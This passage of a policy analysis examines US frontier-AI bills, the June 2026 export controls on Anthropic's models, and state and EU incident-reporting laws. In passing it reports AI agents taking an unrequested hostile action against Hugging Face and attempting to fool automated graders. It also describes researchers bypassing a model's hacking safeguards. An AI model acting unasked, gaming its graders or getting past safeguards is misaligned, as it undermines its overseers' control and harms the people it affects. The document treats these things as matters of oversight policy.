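Rep. Josh Gottheimer said outside testing organizations can help developers but lack the capacity and clearances to replace a government review, according to MeriTalk. In June 2025, he was the senior Democrat on the House subcommittee that oversees the NSA, according to his office's *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Legislation to Defend American AI Innovation* (2025).

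The case for having the NSA test frontier models is that cyberattacks and weapons are the gravest risks these models pose, and that testers need classified knowledge to judge those risks. Only an agency whose staff hold clearances has that knowledge, the argument goes, and the NSA is such an agency.

Neither the claim about the gravest risks nor MeriTalk's account of what the NSA would review includes loss of control. A test might show that a model can break into a company's network, but not whether it would do so unasked. The July attack on Hugging Face was dangerous both because of the capability involved and because nobody had asked for it.

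Supporters can reply that an out-of-control model would probably have to hack into other computers to do serious damage, so testing its hacking ability also measures part of this risk. Gottheimer has proposed other bills that address loss of control more directly. CBS News reported that his Stop Rogue AI Act, also with Lawler, would have NIST write national standards for controlling AI agents. Such standards would not show how a particular model behaves before its release. On November 24, according to Targeted News Service, he and Moran introduced the RSI Safety Act, which concerns recursive self-improvement, or AI that helps build better AI.

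Another defense is that a compulsory test might give false reassurance without an accepted way to measure loss of control. The government could still run simple experiments, such as giving an agent a task that it can finish faster by exceeding its permissions. S. 2938 allows such tests because its definitions cover loss of control and deception of human operators. S. 5616 would have barred its office from requiring tests for anything beyond weapons and cyber risks.

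Testing sometimes requires classified knowledge. Suppose a model finds a way to break into a common type of router. Intelligence analysts may know that a hostile government already uses the same method, or that the router protects an American military base. Either fact would change how seriously officials should take the result. But CAISI found serious weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, and it is far from clear that testers need classified knowledge for most of this work.

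When the NSA relies on secret information, its findings may also stay secret. If the agency told Birch to disable a feature but could not explain why, Birch might remove a useful function and leave the underlying problem in place. The public could not tell whether the recommendation was well founded, mistaken, or a favor to a competitor. Both problems are worse when the recommendation is binding.

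The NSA could reduce them by arranging clearances for a few of the developer's engineers and letting them read the full findings. It already publishes unclassified security advice, including the October guidance on AI incidents. A statute could also require each review to be followed by a short public statement of whether the NSA recommended changes and whether the developer made them. S. 5616 would have required yearly figures for Congress on the number of reviews and their outcomes, though a customer could not learn anything about a particular model from those figures.

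Even when testers do need secrets, other agencies besides the NSA have them. The Energy Department's weapons laboratories can judge much better than the NSA whether a model's advice would help someone build a nuclear bomb. Biological weapons require different expertise, which the NSA is unlikely to have in depth because it specializes in codebreaking and hacking. The bill may partly reflect this, since neither MeriTalk nor New Jersey 101.5 lists nuclear weapons among the things the NSA would review.

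The NSA could borrow experts, because the bill provides for coordination with other designated officials. S. 5616 went further by requiring eight agencies, including the NSA, to each lend at least one employee to that bill's review office for at least a year. Khan cautions that the clearances and data-sharing arrangements for this kind of cooperation do not yet exist in usable form. Congress would need to set them up before the first deadlines took effect.

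The most serious objection is that the NSA exploits some software flaws for spying, and the bill would give it up to 60 days with a new hacking model before the public had access. If a test uncovered unknown flaws in widely used software, the agency might be tempted to keep some secret for its own operations. It might also prefer that a developer restrict a strong hacking model to government users even when better safeguards would make public release safe enough.

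Keeping flaws secret has caused harm before. In 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published an NSA hacking tool that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Attackers soon used it in WannaCry, malicious software that disrupted hospitals in Britain and computers in many other countries.

Defenders of the NSA can answer that its staff break into computer systems professionally and are therefore the best judges of whether a model can do it. The agency also reports flaws to the companies affected. In January 2020, it told Microsoft about a serious weakness in Windows and let the company credit it publicly. Through a separate government process, several agencies decide together whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret. However, that process deals with individual flaws and was not designed to decide whether a company may release a model.

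Congress could use the NSA's skill while reducing the conflict. The law could bar the agency from using a submitted model in its operations, require it to delete any copies after the review, and have it report flaws found during testing to the software's makers by default. An inspector general with access to the test records could check whether the agency complied. Foreign customers might still suspect that the NSA had tampered with a model, so the agency should not be able to alter the version that a developer releases.

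The case for having the NSA test models is therefore good for hacking risks and weak for everything else. It would be better for the Commerce Department to run the review and decide which recommendations a developer must follow, with the NSA testing for cyber risks and the Energy Department for nuclear ones. The NSA could then warn about a model without also deciding whether the public gets it. This would take more coordination than a review by one agency, and 30 days might be too short unless the agencies tested at the same time.

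### Models that developers use internally

All three proposals tie compulsory reviews to release. S. 2938 defines deployment as giving someone access outside the developer's custody, and S. 5616 did the same. In the NSA example, Birch could have finished training its model at the beginning of January and used it to write code and run experiments for four months before submitting it on May 1. A review could prolong this internal use, because a company can keep using a model for its own work while it waits for permission to release it.

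A review before public release would also have come too late to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, and a developer that never planned to sell a model could avoid the NSA's review.

S. 2938 comes closest to filling the gap. Because the bill covers companies from the start of a training run, the Energy Department could ask for the weights of an unreleased model and fine a developer that refused. The developer might argue that the bill doesn't apply to a model it uses only internally, because such a model is not "for use in interstate or foreign commerce." Even if that argument failed and testers found the model dangerous, the ban on deployment would not stop the company from using it internally.

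OpenAI acknowledged in its blueprint that evaluations at release may not show governments enough about how models develop. It proposed periodic assessments by organizations that CAISI certifies, and highly capable internal deployments would be among the first assessed. These assessments could reveal poor security or monitoring, but a model might cause damage between assessments.

Congress could also require a check before developers connect a new model to the internet or let it work unattended, followed by the full review before release. At the middle rate in the workload table, this would raise the number of reviews from 30 to 45 a year. The early check would have to be short, since testing and ordinary research often require these steps. It would also need a rule for models that developers keep training while using them, because such a model may acquire a dangerous ability months after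 it passes.

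## What the government may do about a dangerous model

No federal statute written for AI allows officials to stop a model that a report or a test shows to be dangerous. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law instead, and Anthropic had to take two models offline. Two bills in House committees, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, would each create an emergency power to suspend a model.

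### The June export controls

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9 as two versions of the same model. Fable 5, the version for the general public, had strong safeguards against hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a few partners could use it, for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

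Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly raised the matter with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Lau and colleagues write that senior officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily, but that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused because he considered the bypass too narrow to justify withdrawing them.

At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to get a license before exporting either model or giving any foreign person access, including its own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, says Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department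 Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans.

Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the letter gave no details of that concern and that the company understood the real problem to be the bypass. The two reasons call for different remedies, because a company can reduce the risk of diversion by controlling who uses a model, but a bypass works for any user, including an American criminal whom export law does not reach.

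Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted speculation about a third reason, that the government was singling out Anthropic. The Pentagon had labeled the company a supply chain risk in February. The government has not published anything that settles the question.

The danger may have been small. When Anthropic repeated the Amazon test, several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including its own Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic was testing its own product, but the Commerce Department has not published any contradictory results. Anthropic also says that researchers at CAISI, which is part of the department, tested both the new safeguards and the old ones that had supposedly failed, and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

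### Whether using a model counts as an export

The department sent an "is informed" letter, which confidentially tells one company that it now needs a license for a particular transaction. According to Just Security, the department has often sent such letters to chip exporters but had never sent one this broad.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* casts doubt on the letter's legal basis. Under export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States can count as a "deemed export," but only if the company releases the technology or its source code. Someone who types a question into Fable never sees its weights or code. The department itself has said that potential access is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

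The department's best reply is that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation. The essay answers that export rules do not treat sharing a program's machine-readable form as a deemed export, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. This is a good answer for ordinary users, but it does not cover foreign employees who can open the weights themselves. The essay accepts that such access probably is a release.

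Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company with developers in Canada, sued the government on June 23, claiming "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm. Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress had already asked, in Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process for controlling an emerging technology. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export bureau, later told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that the law required none.

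### How the controls ended

White House officials at first said they would allow the models back only if Anthropic guaranteed that nobody could get around the safeguards on any of its frontier models. Lau and colleagues note that security experts thought this might be impossible. The Commerce Department settled for less, and on June 26 it allowed Mythos 5 to return to about 100 approved companies, federal agencies and national laboratories. The department's letter said that talks with the company had "yielded significant progress," according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). A department spokesman told Fortune (2026) that officials had worked "to ensure America remains the global leader in AI while safeguarding our security."

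Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on June 30, after 18 days. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time, although it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Lutnick wrote on X that the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Bove (2026).

According to the German broadcaster DW, Anthropic also promised to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick wrote that the department "reserves the right to reevaluate" if the company breaks its commitments. Anthropic thus took on a reporting duty that Congress has not imposed on anyone, under the threat of losing its main products again.

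In late June, the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to organizations that officials had vetted. OpenAI had planned no such limit but agreed. The request was not a legal order, so OpenAI had nothing to appeal. In a leaked memo, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this a departure from the company's "preferred" method and hoped for a more "sustainable" one. Dean Ball, who was about to join OpenAI after writing much of the administration's AI plan, complained that approval requirements "change constantly and are always a secret, even to the administration itself."

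### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a frontier model's development, deployment or internal use. In the text before the U.S. House of Representatives, the process has five steps:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk." The developer gets notice, a chance to fix the problem and a chance to be heard, unless the Secretary explains in writing that the danger leaves no time.
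2. The Secretary serves a provisional order, which takes effect immediately and lasts up to 45 days.
3. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must rule within 30 days of the request. The Secretary must share the information behind the order and bears the burden of showing that "adequate evidence" supports it.
4. After that ruling, or once the time to request a hearing has passed, the Secretary may issue a final order based on a written finding. It lasts up to 90 days, and the Secretary may renew it any number of times, but only on a new finding each time.
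5. The developer may challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which can set it aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful. The order normally stays in force during the case.

An order could be narrow, for example by barring only certain users or applying only until the developer installs a particular safeguard. It would have to state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary would have 14 days to answer a developer's request to do so. Four congressional committees would receive a copy of each order within three days and a report on the use of the power twice a year. The public would see redacted final orders but not provisional ones.

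Anyone who violated an order could owe up to $10 million per violation per day. That is nearly twice the average daily revenue of Birch, the invented developer. A willful violation could also bring up to ten years in prison.

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk." But a catastrophic risk is only a chance of harm, so a model can present one today even if no disaster is near. Read literally, the definition would let the Secretary suspend any model that has a foreseeable and material chance of contributing to a mass-casualty attack. The word "imminent" suggests the sponsors meant something narrower. Congress could require a finding that the harm is likely to occur within a stated period unless the government acts.

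Section 8 also requires the Secretary to prepare a technical assessment for a final order only if the department has already published methods that bear on the finding. The section does not require the department to publish any methods, so a department that has published none needs less evidence for a final order.

A developer would have little protection during the first 45 days. The Secretary, or a hearing officer the Secretary chooses, would rule on the Secretary's own order. No court could review a provisional order until a final one followed, except on a claim that section 8 or the Secretary's authority is unconstitutional. Supporters can answer that a judge may need weeks to understand a technical emergency, and that the Secretary could not issue a second provisional order on the same facts. Still, a judge could hear both sides within a few days while the order stayed in effect, as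 judges already do in other urgent cases.

### The June case under section 8

Suppose that section 8 had been law in June, that both models exceeded its compute threshold, and that Lutnick had served a provisional order instead of the export letter.

| Date | What happened | What section 8 would have meant |
|---|---|---|
| June 12 | Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply | Notice and a chance to fix the problem first, or a written reason for skipping them |
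| June 15 | Congress had received no formal explanation | Last day to send the order and its basis to four committees |
| June 22 | Both models were offline | Last day for Anthropic to request a hearing |
| June 23 | Legion LegalTech sued | No court review yet, apart from constitutional claims |
| June 30 | Lutnick lifted the last controls | Lutnick must lift the order if its conditions are met or the risk has passed |
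| July 22 | Both models were back in use | Latest date for a ruling after the hearing |
| July 27 | Both models were back in use | The provisional order expires |

The hearing might well have come too late to matter. Even if Anthropic had requested one on June 12, the Secretary could have waited until July 12 to rule, nearly two weeks after the controls actually ended. The lawsuit would have fared no better. (Existing law is not generous either, since the export-control statute exempts most of the department's decisions from ordinary court review.)

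The chance to fix the problem would have helped Anthropic more. It trained the new filter in less than three weeks, and Lutnick could have restricted only hacking-related requests during that time, so that hospitals and software companies could keep using Fable for other work. Lutnick would also have had trouble requiring promises about future models before he allowed the existing ones to return, because section 8 ties the end of an order to the risk that justified it.

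Lutnick might not have been able to issue the order. The risk from a hacking tool counts as catastrophic only if the tool provides help "that is not publicly available," and Anthropic could have pointed to the other models that found the same flaws. The government could have answered that Fable used the same model as Mythos 5, so a better bypass might have given users access to much more dangerous abilities. That worry is reasonable, but the Amazon report alone would have been weak evidence of an imminent catastrophe.

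The questions in the June 18 letter to Lutnick closely match these protections. The signers asked what evidence he had, whether Anthropic had been able to fix the problem, and what would end the controls. Two signers, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, introduced the FRONTIER Act five weeks later, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported.

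### An exclusive power with a gap

Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could rely on another law only if that law expressly referred to section 8. A developer could sue to block an action that broke this rule.

Because the rule depends on the government's reason for acting, officials could have more freedom to act on a lesser danger than on a catastrophic one. The June letter cited diversion to foreign military intelligence, not catastrophe. If Lutnick sent the same letter after the bill became law, Anthropic would have to persuade a court that fear of a catastrophe was a substantial part of his real reason. Courts are often reluctant to question a national security explanation.

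Congress should not abolish export controls on AI to solve this problem, because the government has a strong interest in keeping model weights from hostile actors. It could instead let the department keep controlling transfers of weights, but require the notice, reasons and time limits in section 8 whenever an order would cut off ordinary users. This would not cover the GPT-5.6 request. Developers can already refuse such requests, so declaring them unenforceable would add little.

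### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Nathaniel Moran and Ted Lieu, a Democrat who also signed the June letter, introduced a rival proposal on July 23. Their AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would give the power to the Secretary of Homeland Security. The comparison below draws on Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) and on Broadband Breakfast.

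| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Commerce Secretary | Homeland Security Secretary, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence |
| Developers covered | Any frontier developer | Companies earning at least $500 million a year from a system that cost over $100 million in computing to train |
| Grounds for an order | Present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | Events such as 10 deaths, $100 million in economic damage, loss of control, or a model hiding its abilities or evading shutdown |
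| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Highest penalty for defying an order | $10 million per violation per day | $20 million per day |

The Kill Switch Act has one useful requirement that the FRONTIER Act lacks. Companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop, slow or suspend their systems, under rules due 90 days after enactment. Anthropic could switch Fable off within hours because people reached it through servers that Anthropic controlled. A company may find it much harder to stop thousands of agents working unattended on other people's machines, and a government order to stop them would have little effect if the company could not carry it out.

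The Kill Switch Act's main weakness is its narrow coverage. It would not cover Alder, the invented research company, because Alder's revenue is too low, but the FRONTIER Act would. The Kill Switch Act also applies only to systems that a company offers to others, and it excludes incidents during structured testing. Lieu cited the attack on Hugging Face as a reason for the bill, yet both limits would probably have excluded that attack. Section 8 covers internal use, so the Secretary could at least have considered an order.

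Neither set of triggers fits the June case well. Nobody had died, and a person, not the model, had defeated the safeguards. A Homeland Security Secretary who acted only on the events listed in the table would probably have taken no action against Fable.

Lieu wants Congress to pass his bill before the session ends. If Congress passed both bills, the Kill Switch Act would need to mention section 8, or a developer could argue that Homeland Security's orders were unenforceable.

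Foreign governments have reason to watch these bills, because the June controls cut off their citizens too. In July, according to Politico, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told American diplomats to counter talk of a "kill switch" in American technology. That will be harder if Congress passes a law with that name, though allies might prefer published rules to another secret letter.

### Fines for failing to report

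The FRONTIER Act sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day for a late incident report, separate from its emergency orders. The same maximum applies to violations of the other duties in section 4, such as publishing a transparency report and following a framework.

The U.S. Attorney General could sue to collect these penalties. A state attorney general who had opted in to receive the reports could also sue, normally after notifying the federal government. The U.S. Attorney General could join a state's case, and a federal suit over the same violation would put the state's case on hold. The Under Secretary, who would know most about a company's filings, could not sue, and section 4 gives victims no right to sue. Only the U.S. Attorney General could enforce an emergency order.

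Federal and state attorneys general could also ask a court to order compliance. This could matter more than the fines, because a large developer must follow its own framework. If Birch had promised not to release a model that scored above a certain level on a test and then prepared to release one, a court could hold it to the promise without finding that a catastrophe was imminent. But a developer that accurately reports a serious danger and breaks no promise has not violated section 4. Unless the danger is imminent, the government could do little under the bill to make that developer fix it.

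### Whether the threat of a shutdown discourages reporting

The official who receives incident reports would also advise on suspensions, so a developer might fear that an honest report would lead to the suspension of its main product. It might then report fewer incidents or describe them more mildly.

Suppose Birch discovers a reportable incident, and reporting it brings a 20 percent chance of a 45-day suspension. The suspension would cost Birch all its revenue for that period, about $250 million, so the expected cost of reporting is $50 million. If Birch hides the incident, suppose there is a 30 percent chance that someone discovers it after 90 days, when the maximum fine for the late report has reached $90 million. The expected fine is $27 million, so hiding looks cheaper. But if discovery would also lead to a 45-day suspension, the fine and lost revenue would total $340 million, and the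 expected cost of hiding would rise to $102 million.

On these figures, the fine alone would not make reporting a fault less costly than hiding it, but the threat of a suspension after a cover-up would. If the chance of discovery is below about 15 percent, hiding the fault costs less even with the suspension included. The figures leave out lawsuits and lost customers, which would make hiding riskier, and the hope of quietly fixing the fault, which makes hiding more tempting.

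The events of the summer are weak evidence either way. After the June controls, Anthropic set up a program for outside researchers to submit bypasses and promised to tell the government quickly about significant ones. But it announced these measures as it was getting its models back, and it had already been unusually willing to share information. OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack three weeks after the controls ended, but the victim had already gone public. This record also excludes any incidents that companies chose not to disclose.

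Outside researchers could also become more cautious. The June controls grew out of a report by researchers at another company. Developers might now place tighter limits on what testers may share, and testers might hesitate to send a minor finding to officials who could shut down a whole model. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google are drafting a common scale for rating bypasses, which would help with both problems. It would score a bypass on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Based on Anthropic's description, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first criterion.

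The main reply to the fear of a shutdown is that the government needs reports so that it can act on them. If thieves have copied a model's weights, or a model is attacking hospitals, officials cannot promise to leave the developer alone just because it was honest. The government would also hear from the largest developers' licensed verifiers, who would have to refer imminent dangers to the Secretary within 72 hours.

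The bill could still make it safer for developers to report problems. As written, a developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem before an order only if the Secretary thinks there is time, and a company that reports promptly is treated no better than one that is caught. Congress could guarantee that chance to any developer that reports on time and proposes a repair, except when waiting even a few days would put lives at risk. It could also direct courts to reduce fines for late reports when the company came forward on its own. A developer with a fixable fault would then have good reason to report it. One that had lost control of its model's weights would gain little from a chance to make repairs, so the government would still have to rely mainly on fines and outside detection in such cases.

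## Reporting duties in the states and the European Union

California and the European Union require AI developers to report on their models' dangers, and similar laws take effect in New York and Illinois on January 1, 2027. Congress has not passed such a requirement. The table compares these four laws with the FRONTIER Act, which is still a bill.

| Law | Who files | What | To whom | By when | Highest penalty |
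|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force) | Frontier developers, with more duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Framework, transparency reports, internal-use summaries, incident reports | The public; Office of Emergency Services for summaries and incidents | Transparency report by deployment; summaries every three months; incidents in 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | Same as California | Same as California, plus registration | The public; an office in the Department of Financial Services | Same as California, but incidents in 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
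| Illinois SB 315 (from January 1, 2027) | Same as California | Same as New York, plus yearly audits | The public; the state emergency agency; the attorney general for incidents and audits | Incidents in 72 hours; framework and audits from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU AI Act and code of practice (in force) | Providers of models with "systemic risk" | Notification, framework, model reports, incident reports | The Commission's AI Office | Model report by market release; incidents in 2 to 15 days | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
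| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Frontier developers, with more duties for two larger tiers | Same as Illinois, plus IVO assessments for the largest | The public; Under Secretary of Commerce | Same as New York; framework a year after enactment | $1 million per violation per day |

The three state laws and the FRONTIER Act also give a developer 24 hours to alert a suitable authority when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

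### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer by the usual threshold of 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer is one that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about a new model, such as its intended uses, and report critical safety incidents. Large developers must also publish and follow a framework, summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments in each transparency report, and send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use. These summaries are due every three months, but a large developer can choose any other reasonable schedule without the office's consent.

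The law's civil penalties apply only to large developers. Alder, the hypothetical research company with almost no customers, would have to report an incident to California but would face no civil penalty for failing to report it.

SB 53 defines incidents much more narrowly than the FRONTIER Act does. A theft of model weights or a loss of control counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If thieves copied Birch's weights, Birch would not have to tell California until someone was hurt, when it would be too late to stop the thieves from using the model. A developer must report a model that deceives it even if no one is injured, but only if the deception demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The July attack on Hugging Face caused no known injuries, so OpenAI would have had to report to California only if its agents' attempts to fool automated graders met that test.

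SB 53 restricts misleading statements more broadly than the FRONTIER Act, which bans only knowing falsehoods in transparency reports. SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading claims about catastrophic risk anywhere, so an executive who misdescribed a model's dangers in an interview could put the company in violation. It also bars large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their frameworks.

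SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may warn the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for these warnings and update the employee monthly on the investigation. An engineer with unrelated duties who notices the same danger does not have these protections, although California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report illegal conduct.

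### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on December 19, 2025, and amendments to it on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that she had objected that the original bill imposed broad duties without enough detail, and that the amendments aligned the act with California's law.

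The amended text from the New York State Legislature keeps California's size tiers and its injury requirement for incidents, but is stricter in other ways. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, and their frameworks must describe their practices "in detail." A large developer needs the state's agreement to depart from the three-month schedule for internal-use summaries. It must also file a statement of its ownership and contacts, renew it every two years or sooner if the details change, and pay a share of the new office's running costs.

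That office is part of the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers and already gives them 72 hours to report cybersecurity incidents. The department can also write rules on AI reporting, so it could specify how much detail a framework needs.

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Developers send internal-use summaries to the state's emergency management and homeland security agency, and incident reports to both that agency and the attorney general, according to the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). The 72-hour period for reporting an incident begins when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe one has occurred, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency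 and audit requirements*.

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require independent audits. Registration and whistleblower protection begin in January 2027, but large developers have until January 1, 2028, to meet the framework and audit requirements, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

Carahsoft's *IL AI Safety Measures Act* notes that only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 315. Illinois developers must also send their incident reports directly to the attorney general, whereas in California and New York the reports go first to a separate office. A company worried about being sued therefore has more reason to be candid in those two states, but only slightly more, because New York's office must consider passing reports on to the attorney general.

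### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, a regulation adopted in 2024, covers general-purpose AI models on the European market wherever their developers are based. It places extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk" and presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses this risk. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model reaches the threshold or the company learns that it will, so notice may be due while the model is still in training.

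The Act requires companies to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay," but does not set a number of days. A code of practice published in July 2025 provides the details. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to give the AI Office a framework, a report on each covered model by the time they put it on the market, and a first incident report within these limits:

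- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

The reporting periods start when the company learns that its model was involved. A single death is enough to require a report, which is far below the American threshold for catastrophic harm. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that declines must show the Commission that it meets the Act's requirements some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

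Under the EU code, companies give the AI Office the full model report and publish summaries only where these help to assess or reduce the risks. California requires publication but lets companies withhold the redacted passages even from the state. The FRONTIER Act would require companies to publish a version of the report and send the full text to the Commerce Department.

European fines can also be much larger. Birch earns about $2 billion a year, so its maximum fine would be about $60 million, compared with $1 million for one violation in California. The Commission can also restrict a model or order its recall.

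European guidance is clearer than state law about companies that adapt someone else's model. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company generally takes on a developer's duties if its changes use more than a third of the compute that went into the original model. Cedar, the invented legal-software company, used one two-thousandth of the original compute and would be exempt from those duties. SB 53 and the RAISE Act contain the same ambiguous sentence about later fine-tuning as the FRONTIER Act, so Cedar's position is already uncertain in California.

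### What companies have filed

The published frameworks are the most visible result of SB 53, and their quality varies. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, contrasts xAI's "barebones" framework, which describes its practices in general terms, with its competitors' more detailed ones. He sees no realistic way for California to demand more, because the law requires a company to address each topic but sets no minimum quality.

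Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal where developers submit confidential incident reports and internal-use summaries, but gives no count of either. SB 53 exempts both from the state's public records law. The public therefore does not know whether any developer has reported an incident, and no penalty under SB 53 is publicly known.

Starting January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce anonymized yearly summaries of the incidents it has reviewed. A first summary with no incidents would be weak evidence of safety, because a company could lose control of a model several times without having to report it, as long as no one was injured. New York's yearly reports begin in 2028.

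On August 2, 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models, and it issued requests for information that month. A request must state its purpose and set a deadline, and the Commission can fine a company that gives incorrect or misleading information. A request is not an accusation that a company broke the law. No fine under these rules is publicly known, and the AI Office does not publish the model reports or incident reports it receives.

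### What the FRONTIER Act takes from the states

Much of the text of the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives comes from California's SB 53, including most of the definition of catastrophic risk, the contents of frameworks and the quarterly internal-use summaries. The registration rules closely follow New York's, including the 5 percent ownership threshold. The deadline for reporting incidents also appears to come from New York. The June draft had California's 15-day deadline, but the July bill has New York's 72-hour deadline and nearly the same wording as New York's law for when the 72 hours begin.

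Copying from SB 53 created some problems in the FRONTIER Act. SB 53 has two lists of what transparency reports must include, one of basic facts for every developer and one of risk assessments for large developers only. The FRONTIER Act merges the lists, which is probably why it requires small developers to provide assessments under a framework they do not need to have.

The bill mainly adds federal minimum standards for frameworks, licensed verifiers for the largest companies, and emergency orders. It also removes the condition that stolen weights or loss of control must cause injury before they have to be reported, so officials would learn of these events while they could still limit the damage.

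Federal fines also accumulate daily. In California, a late incident report might cost no more than $1 million if a court treated the whole delay as one violation. The Future of Privacy Forum suggested that the June draft, which had the same daily formula, might be less strict than the state laws because those laws do not clearly limit a continuing violation to $1 million a day. State fines could be higher if a state counted many violations in one day, but the federal fine for a single late report would be far larger.

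Unlike SB 53, the bill has no whistleblower section and does not expressly exempt incident reports from public-records requests. SB 53 also requires frameworks to cover the risk that a model used internally will get around the company's oversight. The federal list covers the decision to use a model internally but not that risk, although the Under Secretary could add it by rule.

### From the executive order to the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause

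In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The administration then tried to limit those laws without Congress. In Executive Order 14365 of December 2025, it created a task force to sue states, told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that had them. It also directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. But it is doubtful that Congress has given the commission authority over AI developers.

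The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have blocked states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. According to Roll Call, a document from Trahan's office described the three state frontier laws as being "federalized" and said the draft would also preempt a California law that requires developers to summarize their training data. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the draft could displace the three frontier laws.

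The FRONTIER Act would bar states from regulating AI developers on three subjects: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers manage that risk, and incident reports. States could still protect minors, regulate businesses that use AI, and enforce general laws that do not target developers. They could also set rules for the AI systems they buy, so California might still require a framework from any company that wanted a state contract.

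SB 53's whistleblower protections might survive as well, because the clause covers disclosures "by a developer", not by its employees. But an employee's right to report violations of SB 53 would have little effect if the state could no longer enforce the rest of the law.

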